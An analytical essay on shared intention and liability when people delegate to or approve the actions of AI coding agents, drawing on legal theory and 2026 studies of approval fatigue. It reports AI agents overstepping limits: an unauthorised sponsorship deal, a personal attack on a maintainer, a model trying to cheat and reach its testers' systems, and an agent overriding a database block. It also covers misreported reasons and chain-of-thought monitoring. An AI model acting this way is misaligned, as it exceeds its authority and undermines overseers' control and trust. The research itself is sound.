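Some users already think of AI agents as staff. Kyle Wild, a software engineer who lets one text his friends and pay his parking tickets, told the Times that human employees make mistakes too. In law, liability for harm a worker causes depends largely on whether the worker is an employee or a contractor. An employer who controls how the work gets done is generally liable for harm employees cause in the course of it, while a client who asks a contractor only for a result is generally not liable for how the contractor achieves it.

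Heyneman chose none of the contacts, messages or terms, so Yao compares him to a contractor's client. A human contractor would be liable for her own methods. Since an AI agent can't pay damages, Yao would place the liability on the company that built or deployed it, much as if the company had given a contractor dangerous tools without limiting their use. When an AI agent drifts from the task altogether, Yao thinks the user's liability ends and the company should be liable even without proof of negligence.

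Under this comparison, a developer who reads and approves all sixty actions controls the methods, so she looks like an employer, while one who goes home looks like a client. On this test alone, reviewing the actions would make her more likely to be held responsible. Yao partly avoids this problem by allowing that users who knowingly give an AI agent blanket authority to make contracts or payments may share the fault. But someone who never thought about how much authority she was giving might still bear less of the fault than someone who tried to keep control.

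To choose between the comparisons, a court would examine the log of the interaction and ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the AI agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the AI agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible, legally significant or harmful to outsiders?

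If sponsors get to speak, agreeing to a sponsorship is a means to the goal Heyneman had set in the Davos case, so the case is still one of joint planning even though he never authorized that means. He had let the AI agent send messages, but in Yao's view a general request to arrange access is not permission to commit him to a five-figure sum. The agent made this commitment to an outside party while he slept, and it should have asked him first.

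Heyneman had therefore authorized the AI agent to contact people and negotiate for a slot or a meeting. He learned of the sponsorship only after the AI agent had agreed to it, so it was never part of a common plan. Yao describes this as a failure of interlocking, because Heyneman's plan specified only the goal and the AI agent decided the rest alone. Lee recommends letting an AI agent draft any number of emails but requiring it to check with the human before sending one. Under that rule, Heyneman would have seen the offer before the AI agent accepted it, although the negotiation would have had to wait until he woke up.

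The second question can be hard to answer. In another of Yao's cases, an AI agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and write a blog. Yao divides the incident into stages and regards writing the attack as closer to drift than to joint planning. But one could also describe the attack as a way to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, which would connect it to the original goal. The answer may depend on how the AI agent described its subgoals. Yao also acknowledges that the company most likely to be liable often controls the log, and suggests that courts hold missing records against that company.

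### Whether delegation needs any sharing

A critic could accept Yao's conclusions about Davos and still see no need for Bratman's account of shared intention. The four questions concern goals, means, permission and confirmation, and a court could ask them about a human contractor without assuming that she and her client shared an intention.

Köhler thinks ordinary norms for using instruments are enough. Police dog trainers must train their dogs well and warn users of the risks, and handlers must protect bystanders. If nobody can predict how an armed robot will carry out its task, using it is reckless. If everyone took due care and the risk was low, any harm was an accident, and nobody is to blame. By these norms, Tasklet's makers should perhaps have limited what it could promise, and Heyneman should not have let it negotiate unsupervised.

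Yao grants much of this. Control, authorization, reliance and foreseeability were already part of the law, and Yao doesn't derive any rules of liability from Bratman. But Yao replies that Bratman's conditions explain why these factors matter and help to find where a long series of steps went wrong. A check of permissions might have found only that the AI agent was allowed to send text messages, when the problem was that its plan included a promise that Heyneman's plan did not.

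This is a good reason to compare the two plans, but it doesn't show that the human and the agent shared a plan. A court can compare a contractor's work with the client's instructions because the two are separate.

Still, Köhler's dogs are an imperfect comparison. A police dog that bites a bystander is out of control, whereas the AI agent at Davos was pursuing the goal Heyneman gave it, by a means he might have accepted at a lower price. To say what it did wrong, we need to know which choices he had left to it. He also had to make his limits clear, and the AI agent had to treat them as limits on its own plans. Delegation therefore involves about half of what Bratman requires, because only the delegate has to take up the other's plan.

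The delegation view describes Heyneman's evening well, and also that of the developer who goes home. It is less accurate when she reads and accepts the six steps, because she has then adopted the AI agent's plan before leaving it to work. It is least accurate when she answers sixty prompts. The table's name was in the 52nd prompt and she clicked "approve", so she can hardly say she left the choice of tables to the AI agent, unless a person can approve a command without deciding on it.

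## Whether a person who approves an action intends it

People can approve commands without deciding on them, and several researchers tried in 2026 to measure how often they do. This matters for every view on which the developer and the AI agent share something. Bratman requires her to intend the joint removal, and Gilbert requires her to be ready to commit herself, which is hard to do with a command she hasn't read. Even someone who delegates has to decide what to leave to the other party. If the developer clicks "approve" only to get rid of a prompt, the click is no evidence that she intends the removal, is ready to commit herself, or has decided what to delegate, however well the AI agent can plan.

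### One dangerous prompt in each session

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it was making automated review the default in Claude Code, it published an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. A research vendor hired them for a coding study. They worked in a test environment on code that was not their own, and they knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

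The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it would have allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both missed 110. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while automated review's rate stayed flat.

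The testers had little to lose and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test would do harm, so they might have been less careful than they would be with their own company's database. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The decline may have more than one cause, since people who click quickly get through more prompts and so may be overrepresented among those who saw more than 50. Anthropic was also testing its own product, in an announcement that defended a decision it had already made. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve a clearly dangerous command in large numbers, but weaker evidence that 86% of developers would do so at work.

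It also doesn't show what the 910 testers who approved the command were thinking. Some may not have read it, some may have read it without understanding it, and others may have understood it and not cared. Only those who didn't read the command had no attitude to it. The decline over the session suggests that many didn't read it, because people don't usually get worse at understanding commands after seeing 50 of them.

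### What a 97% approval rate proves

According to Anthropic, people accept 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts in real use, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic article. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many users click reflexively, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users reject plans much more often.

A high approval rate alone proves little. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves the other 99%. A reviewer who refuses only 13.6% of the dangerous prompts, and nothing else, approves about 99.9%. Someone who never reads a prompt and approves them all has a rate of 100%, only one percentage point above the perfect reviewer's.

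Real users refuse 3% of prompts, which is three times as many as the perfect reviewer in this example. They must therefore refuse some for other reasons, perhaps because a harmless command isn't what they wanted. If *p* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous commands a reviewer catches, and *f* the share of harmless commands she refuses, then

refusal rate = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*

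If 1% of prompts are dangerous, a reviewer who refuses 3% of all prompts could be catching every dangerous command and refusing 2.0% of the harmless ones, or catching no dangerous commands and refusing 3.0% of the harmless ones. The approval rate is 97% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. It would prove that people were missing dangerous commands only if more than 3% of prompts were dangerous.

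Anthropic also compared harm in sessions with manual approval and sessions with automated review. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. The AI agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

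These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and a model's grades can be wrong. Users also chose whether to approve actions manually, so some of the gap could reflect the kind of work they were doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and those who take similar precautions will do more of their riskiest work with manual approval. Some of the harmful actions may not have produced a prompt at all, since many users have told Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands.

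Still, the comparison distinguishes what a person requests from what she approves. When a prompt appears, a user may approve an action she never requested. She might approve it because she thinks it's a good idea, or because she doesn't notice what it is.

### What other researchers have found

Developers say their attention to permission requests varies. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all alike. However, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.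 If that is true, most developers would read the 52nd prompt at the bookshop.

Many people admit to approving actions without reading them closely, even though people may overestimate how carefully they read. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands and reading passwords, and found that 64% often approved at least one of these without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that AI agents wrote for them, the figure was 61%, not significantly lower than the 67% among the rest. Deleting a database table need not change any code, so a developer who reads every line of code could still miss the deletion.

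Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave AI agents more freedom generally reviewed the remaining approval requests less closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving AI agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used AI agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and see more approval requests.

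Experiments outside Anthropic have found higher catch rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who got a prompt for every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. The rate varied by action. Only 7 of the 34 let the assistant post publicly that the user was traveling, but 30 let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome even if they hadn't asked for it.

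*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) is a programmer's report on a browser game in which players approve or refuse an AI agent's commands against the clock. Over about 409,000 decisions, the average player caught two-thirds of the threats, but some players caught threats by refusing almost everything. About 35% of players caught every threat, and only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the harmless commands. Another 7% approved every command they saw.

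Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people review finished code rather than approval prompts. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the AI agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. So a developer's sincere report that she had checked a command would not establish that she had.

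| Study | Who reviewed | What they had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Dangerous commands | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software | Actions nobody had requested | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Wauters | Players of a browser game | Threatening commands | About 34% of commands | About 66% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | Hidden defects in code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |

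These results don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's, because people find more of what they are looking for when it is common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labeling images missed fewer targets, and raised more false alarms, as the share of images with a target increased. In Yan's experiment and Wauters's game, at least a third of the prompts deserved a refusal, and the game's players knew threats were coming. Yan's prompts were also few and described each action in everyday words. In real work, dangerous commands are rare and arrive among routine ones, so Anthropic's experiment is closer in this respect to a developer's ordinary day.

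The effect of repetition is also older than AI agents. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to computer security warnings as the warnings were repeated, and other research in which Android users paid little attention to permission requests. Hospital staff can develop a related problem, alarm fatigue, when they hear so many unimportant alerts that they stop responding to some important ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the difficulty to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is to step in.

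### What the click is meant to do

The developer clicks "approve" intentionally even if she has stopped reading, but she may not intend everything she does by clicking. Anscombe pointed out that the same act can be intentional under one description and not under another. A man who knows he is sawing a plank, but not that it belongs to Smith, does not intentionally saw Smith's plank. When the developer clicks at the 52nd prompt, she clears the prompt, lets the AI agent continue, and has a table of saved books deleted. If she knows only that she is clearing a prompt, her click expresses no intention about the table.

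People do many things intentionally without paying attention. An experienced driver means to change gear even while talking to a passenger, and a developer who approves a test run in half a second may likewise know what she is approving. But the driver would notice if the gears made a grinding noise. A dangerous command among routine ones is a similar warning sign, and most of Anthropic's testers carried on despite it.

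The testers may still have had intentions about the routine commands. A developer who accepted step six of the plan intends that the tests run, even when she clicks without looking. Her intention comes from the plan, and her click adds no evidence of it because she would have approved any command. The plan is weaker evidence of what she intends at the 52nd prompt, since it mentions "the feature's tables" without specifying which tables those are.

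### Intending this deletion

Suppose instead that she reads the 52nd prompt, recognizes the table's name, remembers that the shop built it for the reading lists, and decides that it should go. She then intends this deletion as a means of removing the feature, even though she is mistaken about the emails. She doesn't intend to stop the emails, and unlike the man at the pump, who knew that the water was poisoned, she doesn't foresee that they will stop.

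Someone who reads a request and agrees to it may still not intend the requested action. A teacher who lets a pupil leave early has considered his request, but she doesn't normally intend that he leave. If he changes his mind and stays, none of her plans has failed. We can test the attitude of a developer who approves an AI agent's request to delete a table by asking what she would do if the agent then left the table alone. If she intended the deletion, she would ask why the table was still there or delete it herself, but she wouldn't mind if she had only given permission.

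A specific intention of this kind can support a shared one. The developer and the AI agent would both be aiming at the deletion as a step in a removal they both aim at, and the AI agent would know this from her click. Its plan would then have an intention of hers to fit with at this step. Her intention would not be enough by itself for a shared one, because she might intend only that the AI agent delete the table for her, as someone intends that a taxi take her home.

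Some prompts give even a careful reader too little information to form a specific intention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a script called setup.py. Whoever approves it authorizes all the code in the script, which the prompt doesn't show, so she can intend the script to run, but not intend it to do anything in particular. The paper links uninformative prompts to 31 of the 290 reports it examined, and automatic approval to 80.

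In other cases the information is available but not in the prompt. The command that players of Wauters's game missed most often was "npm run analyze", which sounds harmless. The AI agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside address, but 65% of players approved it. The bookshop case is slightly different, because the prompt names the table accurately but another feature's use of that table appears only in code that neither the developer nor the AI agent has looked at.

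A refusal can be as unclear as an approval. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several of an AI agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on in some other way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had meant to set. If the developer refuses the 52nd command, she may mean only that the agent should not run that command, or that it should leave the saved books alone. An agent that assumes she means the first might empty the table instead of deleting it.

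### Intending whatever the next step is

Many people who approve commands have no view about most of them. One AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that if the end goal is achieved, "you do not care what commands or outputs the AI is giving". This person intends the result but has, at most, a blanket intention that the next step should happen, whatever it is.

People can share a blanket intention without knowing everything it covers. If two friends agree that one of them will choose a film, both intend to see whatever she picks before either knows what it is. So the developer's ignorance of a step doesn't by itself prevent her from sharing an intention that includes it.

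But the friends' intention has limits that neither of them stated. If she picks a film that lasts nine hours, he can object that this is not what they had in mind, because they were planning a pleasant evening. A developer's blanket intention may have limits too. The developer may intend that the AI agent take whatever next step the removal requires, or that it do whatever is in the prompt.

With the first of these, she can share an intention to remove the reading lists without thinking about each command separately. But at the 52nd prompt, she approves something that this intention does not cover, although neither she nor the AI agent realizes it. The command deletes a table that the shop's emails still need, and the shop could have removed the reading lists without deleting it.

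The second intention would cover the deletion, but it would also cover deleting every customer's account or restoring the reading lists. In Bratman's theory, an intention is useful for planning partly because it rules out options that conflict with it, and this one rules out nothing. The AI agent could not adjust its plan to fit hers, because any plan would fit. She has only given it permission. She might reply that she trusts the AI agent to propose only sensible steps. That could be a good reason to delegate, but the limits would then come from the AI agent's judgment, not her intention.

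It is often hard to tell whether a person's intention has limits. Approving one bad command doesn't prove that it has none, because people with limits sometimes fail to check a command against them. Yan's participants evidently had some limits, since far more of them accepted the call to the airport than the public post. Late in a session, Anthropic's testers refused only about one dangerous command in twenty, so any who meant to approve only what the task required were rarely applying that limit, and having it in mind made little practical difference.

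### Having a policy of letting the AI agent proceed

A policy, such as never answering work email on Sundays, is an intention about a type of situation rather than a single occasion. Someone who has one doesn't need to think the matter through every time. A developer who approves fifty commands without deliberation may be following a policy of letting the AI agent work unless a command would delete something, which could be sensible.

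Many developers have put such policies into their settings. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let it run certain commands without asking. About 43% had rules that let it run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows it to do almost anything. Some of these users may not have realized how much they were allowing, in which case their rules are broader than the policies they had in mind.

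Repeated approvals are weaker evidence of a policy than a written rule. Salerno and colleagues warn that people may repeatedly approve the same kind of request because they are tired or have a deadline, and that software should not treat these approvals as a lasting preference. Anthropic found a similar problem when it built its automated review. In most of the failures it examined, the reviewing model identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to it. For example, a user who asks an AI agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the record of earlier versions.

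People outside software mostly decline to adopt a policy when they have the chance. Another 35 of Yan's participants set rules before the simulated day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information), they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Yan distinguishes between having a preference and committing to a rule, and choosing "ask" expresses only a preference for deciding later.

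The participants with rules later approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were prompted about, while the participants who got a prompt for every action approved 40%. This comparison isn't quite fair, because people who had chosen "never" for an action weren't prompted about it, so those prompts went to more permissive participants. Still, the participants with rules blocked less overall than the other group, even counting what the rules blocked automatically. They reported feeling just as much in control.

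If the developer's policy is to approve everything except deletions, the 52nd prompt is one she meant to consider separately, and she breaks her policy by clicking without reading. Such policies seem to be common. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they were less likely to let an AI agent delete files than do other things, and 23% said they would never let it delete anything. A developer with this kind of policy who clicks "approve" out of habit has authorized the deletion, but she neither intends it nor has a policy of allowing it.

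If the overseer's policy is to approve everything, she has applied it correctly. But the policy is about her own behavior, and by itself it commits her only to permitting what the agent does. A landlord may have a policy of approving any color his tenants want to paint their walls. That doesn't mean he intends the kitchen to be orange, and if the tenants paint it orange, he hasn't painted it with them.

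Letting the AI agent proceed could better support the claim that the developer shares its intention if she adopted this as her part in a plan, as each of Shapiro's hired painters accepts letting the other do his share. Suppose the developer reads the six steps, accepts them, and decides to let the AI agent carry them out while she stays available to answer questions. She then lets it proceed in order to bring about a removal she intends. But she came to share the intention when she accepted the plan. The sixty clicks add nothing, since she would share it just as much if she turned the prompts off and still answered the AI agent's questions.

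## Whether the human and the AI agent have the same plan

If the developer comes to share an intention by accepting a plan, it matters what she and the AI agent each take the plan to be. The six steps on her screen may differ from what she has in mind and from whatever guides the AI agent once it starts work. Her acceptance shows at most that the steps look right to her.

### How much detail the plans must share

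People can share a plan while holding it in different levels of detail. Bratman requires only that everyone's sub-plans can succeed together, so the developer's plan can leave out details that the AI agent's plan includes. She probably doesn't mind whether the buttons or the pages come first. If she had to agree to every command in advance, she would be planning the whole job herself and would save little by using an AI agent.

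Agreeing only on the goal isn't enough. The two painters both intend to paint the house, but they have different colors in mind. A reasonable standard is that the plans should agree on every detail that could upset something else the developer intends. By this standard, she and the agent don't need to agree on the order of the buttons and pages, but they do need to agree on the list of tables, because she intends the shop to keep emailing its customers. If the site had no other features, it would have been enough to agree on "the feature's tables".

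The standard is hard to apply because the human and the agent may not know in advance which details matter. Each could check the six steps against everything they know and find nothing wrong.

Anthropic estimated that people make most of the planning decisions in Claude Code and leave most execution decisions to the AI agent. This division would work well for removing the reading lists until step five. Anthropic counts the choice of commands as execution, so it would probably attribute the decision to delete the table of saved books to the agent, even though the emails depend on that decision.

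How much an overseer can safely leave open may depend on how well she knows the subject. In the same sessions, an instruction from someone rated a novice at the task led to about 5 actions, compared with 12 for an expert. The gap remained after Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value and the person's occupation. Perhaps experts settle the details that matter, so the AI agent can work longer before it needs another instruction. But an AI model rated people's expertise partly by how precise their directions were, so the difference may come from well-written requests as much as from knowledge of the subject.

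### Planning with an AI agent

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight in their interviews with 17 developers: planning together with the AI agent, setting limits in advance, monitoring the work in real time and reviewing the result. These categories partly reflect the interview questions, since the researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after the work. Microsoft employs the researchers and most of the developers, and nearly all the developers used AI agents several times a week, so the developers' habits may not be typical.

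These developers had practical reasons for planning. One had learned not to leave an AI agent alone with a large project. The agent would make an important technical decision in one part, forget it hours later, and decide differently in another, which produced what the developer called a "hodgepodge". This fits Bratman's view that people make plans partly so that they don't have to settle the same question twice.

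But two parties can accept the same sentence and mean different things by it. Another interviewee imagined asking for a program that plans a trip from X to Y with a break at T. The AI agent adds T to the route, whereas an experienced programmer would see that the program also needs the length of the break. Developers have many such requirements that they don't think to state, such as security and ease of maintenance. Those interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said they couldn't tell in advance how much to spell out. One kept telling AI agents to write in Python even when that seemed obvious.

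The AI agent often can't see the developer's plan either. It has her request, the code, and whatever she has written in her standing instructions. A colleague who had worked at the bookshop for a year would also have heard people talk about the emails.

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with AI agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience. Eleven of the 13 were designing something, not only debugging. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the AI agent, and one asked the AI agent to polish a plan he or a colleague had written. Usually the plan came from the developer and the AI agent adopted it, the reverse of what happens at the bookshop.

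A developer who writes a plan herself at least knows what she means by it. When the AI agent writes it, she has to work out what the steps involve, and she may not be able to. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees said that with an unfamiliar code library, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another gave the same request to two AI agents and felt more confident when their answers matched. Matching answers are some evidence that a plan is sound, but they don't show that it fits what the developer wants, since both AI agents may lack the same information about her.

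The developers Huang and colleagues watched also avoided agreeing to too much at once. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the AI agent carry out more than six at a time. The typical developer in the group requested about two steps per message, and one ended a long set of instructions by asking for "just step 1". Developers who work this way don't need a complete plan at the start, because they can look at the result of each step before they decide on the next. If the bookshop's developer had done this, she would have considered step five on its own and might have asked which tables it covered.

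The survey points to a similar division of labor. Among respondents who mentioned following well-defined plans, 28 thought AI agents were good at it and 2 disagreed. Fewer thought agents were good at drawing up high-level plans, such as the design of a whole system, with 13 in favor and 23 against. Only 2 thought agents were suited to work that requires knowledge of the business, while 15 thought they were not. Huang and colleagues had recruited the respondents from people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so these doubts came mostly from people who were enthusiastic about AI.

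AI agents have improved a lot since those responses in autumn 2025, and many developers would now rate their planning more highly. But even an agent that plans well has to ask which of the shop's activities the developer cares about, unless somebody has written that down.

Both studies describe what experienced people do. Neither compared developers who planned with an AI agent to similar developers who didn't, so neither can show how much planning together reduces conflicts.

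### When the plan stands in for the work

Five of the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took the plan as an accurate account of what the AI agent had done. One looked at the plan, objected if something seemed wrong, and otherwise ignored the work, saying, "I don't care what it does in between." Another wanted to make plans so complete that an AI agent could "blindly follow" them. Reading a plan is much quicker than reading code, and these developers judged the code partly by how good the plan seemed.

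The habit matters for meshing sub-plans because the developer arranges her own plans around the steps she has read. If the AI agent does something else, she is adjusting to steps it isn't taking. She also won't notice the difference when she reviews the result, because she uses the plan as her evidence of what happened.

Suppose the database blocks the AI agent from deleting the table of saved books because the email feature's records refer to it. The agent overrides the block and carries on. It has completed step five as written, and a developer who goes through the plan will see six finished steps. But she won't learn about the block, which was the one clear sign that another part of the shop depended on the table.

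AI agents do take unplanned steps, especially when the obvious route fails. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an extreme case from a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake. The model tried persistently to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. It set off a security alert but did no damage. Eight of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed said that AI agents might do more than asked, such as creating extra files, rewriting whole sections or installing software that the project didn't need. Because of this risk, some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees reviewed everything again after each correction.

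An AI agent can follow the plan exactly and still come into conflict with the developer. In the original bookshop example, the agent followed step five, so comparing the result with the plan would not have revealed the conflict. Several interviewees also treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. At the bookshop, the tests would have revealed the conflict only if one of those remaining covered the emails.

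Dhanorkar and colleagues defend such shortcuts as necessary, because nobody has time to review everything an AI agent does. People rely on each other's plans in the same way. If a colleague says she will repaint the hall on Thursday, nobody checks that she did before going to hang the pictures on Friday. This is reasonable because she would normally mention a change of plan. Relying on an AI agent's plan is reasonable to the extent that the agent also reports changes.

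Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, doubt that a long-held assumption in research on human teams also applies to working with AI agents. The assumption is that team members coordinate well if they notice the same things, understand them in the same way and expect the same things to happen next, and that regular updates keep them in agreement. Lou and colleagues argue that an AI agent can choose new steps partway through a job without the shared norms and accountability that limit what human colleagues do. A company can also update the model between sessions, which can change how the agent behaves from one session to the next.

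They add that updates may even drive the two further apart, for example if the AI agent's summary leaves out a change and the developer's next instruction assumes that nothing has changed. Their argument is conceptual, and they offer no data on how often such things happen. It applies most clearly to long stretches of unsupervised work, and much less to the developers who asked for two steps at a time.

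### Why people reject so many plans

According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to approve single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely. A 39% rejection rate would be hard to explain if most users accepted plans by reflex.

However, a user may reject a plan while agreeing with most of it. Anthropic's announcement doesn't define rejection, and a Claude Code user who wants one small change can choose to keep planning instead of accepting. If that counts as a rejection, many of the rejected plans may have been nearly right. If people eventually accepted every plan after enough changes, 39 rejections for every 61 acceptances would mean about two rounds of revision for every three plans that go ahead. This would resemble the negotiation that developers described in interviews, and it would be better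 evidence of a shared plan than users abandoning the rejected plans.

A plan also contains more to object to than a single command does. Suppose people object to any one step of a plan as rarely as they refuse a prompt, 3% of the time, and reject the whole plan if they object to any step. For a plan with *n* steps,

rejection rate = 1 − 0.97ⁿ

If people rejected each step in a plan as often as they reject a prompt, 3% of the time, they would reject 17% of six-step plans and 39% of sixteen-step plans. So if plans are long, people could reject 39% of plans and only 3% of prompts without giving each step more attention than each prompt. Steps in a plan are also more debatable than most commands. Many developers have an opinion about how to divide up a program, but few have one about a command that lists the files in a folder.

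Users who see plans may also differ from those who don't. A user may switch on planning mode because the task is difficult or because she hasn't decided what she wants, and either way she is likely to ask for changes. She might also reject a plan because she thought of a better idea while the AI agent was writing it.

The 39% figure doesn't show how carefully people read the plans they accept. A developer might question the first two steps, get them changed and accept the other four unread. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the dangerous item was a command in a prompt, so the result doesn't measure how often people catch a dangerous step in a plan. The rejections are good evidence that many people help shape plans, which is the first thing to look for under the planning theory. They are much weaker evidence that an accepted plan matches the developer's own plan in every detail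 that matters to her.

### Adjusting to each other during the work

A good plan leaves some details open, so the developer and the AI agent also have to respond to each other as they go. Anthropic's usage study of February 2026 found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, but experienced users also interrupted more often.

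If Anthropic is right that these users monitor the work instead of checking each action, they may still be responsive to the agent without permission prompts. Similarly, two experienced cooks can notice when each other's pans are about to burn without asking permission before each step.

Anthropic mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so automatic approval may have risen partly because people learned how to change the setting.

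The rise in interruptions may also overstate any increase in attention. Users who turn off the prompt for each action can no longer object by refusing an action, so objections that would have been refusals are counted as interruptions. Anthropic also counted only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the beginning, rather than changing their habits with experience.

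People interrupt Claude for different reasons. The most common one, to supply missing context or a correction, is the kind of adjustment Bratman has in mind. But 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 7% the person already had enough help to go on alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. A developer who interrupts because nothing has happened for ten minutes may know nothing about the work.

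Experienced users did not interrupt the agent in about 91% of turns, which could be true whether they were watching closely or not at all. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which left little to monitor. But by January 2026, about one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, and an average over all turns can't show whether anyone was watching those.

Fewer interruptions can be a sign of better agreement. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But a lack of interruptions could mean either that the overseer's plan matches the AI agent's perfectly or that the overseer isn't watching.

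Some experienced users do monitor the work and correct it. The figures don't show that most do, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did. At most they glanced at the AI agent's actions or reasoning, or noticed that it was taking unusually long. They tended to give it small tasks and could often wait for the result, so their inattention is less worrying than it would be during a long job. But people seem to be less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build AI agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

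An AI agent can stop to ask a person about the plan even when nobody is watching it. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, and in 13% of cases to clarify a vague or incomplete request. These stops let a person fill in a part of the plan that she had left open when the agent needs it. Other stops weren't about the plan. In 12% of cases Claude Code needed a password or other access, and in 21% it needed test results or other diagnostic information.

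Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as planning mode may affect the numbers. Questions are also of limited help because an AI agent asks them when it recognizes that it is unsure, and at the bookshop it may have been quite sure that the table belonged to the reading lists. It would have needed a habit of asking before any deletion, whether or not it had doubts.

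### Whether the AI agent's plan is open to view

Bratman's openness condition requires that each participant can find out what the other intends. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text that researchers call a chain of thought. A developer who can read this text seems better placed to find out what an agent intends than someone working with a human colleague, whose thoughts are private. Any advantage depends on how closely the text matches what guides the model.

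There is a technical reason to expect some correspondence. Nearly all leading AI systems are transformers, which perform a limited number of computing steps in sequence for each token. To work through a longer sequence, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that on tasks that require enough sequential reasoning, the text must contain information that the model uses. The paper also points out that people might not be able to understand that information, because a model could in principle use words in ways that nobody else can decode.

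So far, the reasoning that models write out has mostly been understandable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, judges that this stated reasoning often matches a model's broad reasoning process, but isn't guaranteed to. Researchers test this by measuring how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can detect misbehavior. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. The paper describes leading models as generally but not perfectly monitorable. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who said that about 10% of the time, an AI agent gave the wrong reason for what it had done, just as confidently as usual.

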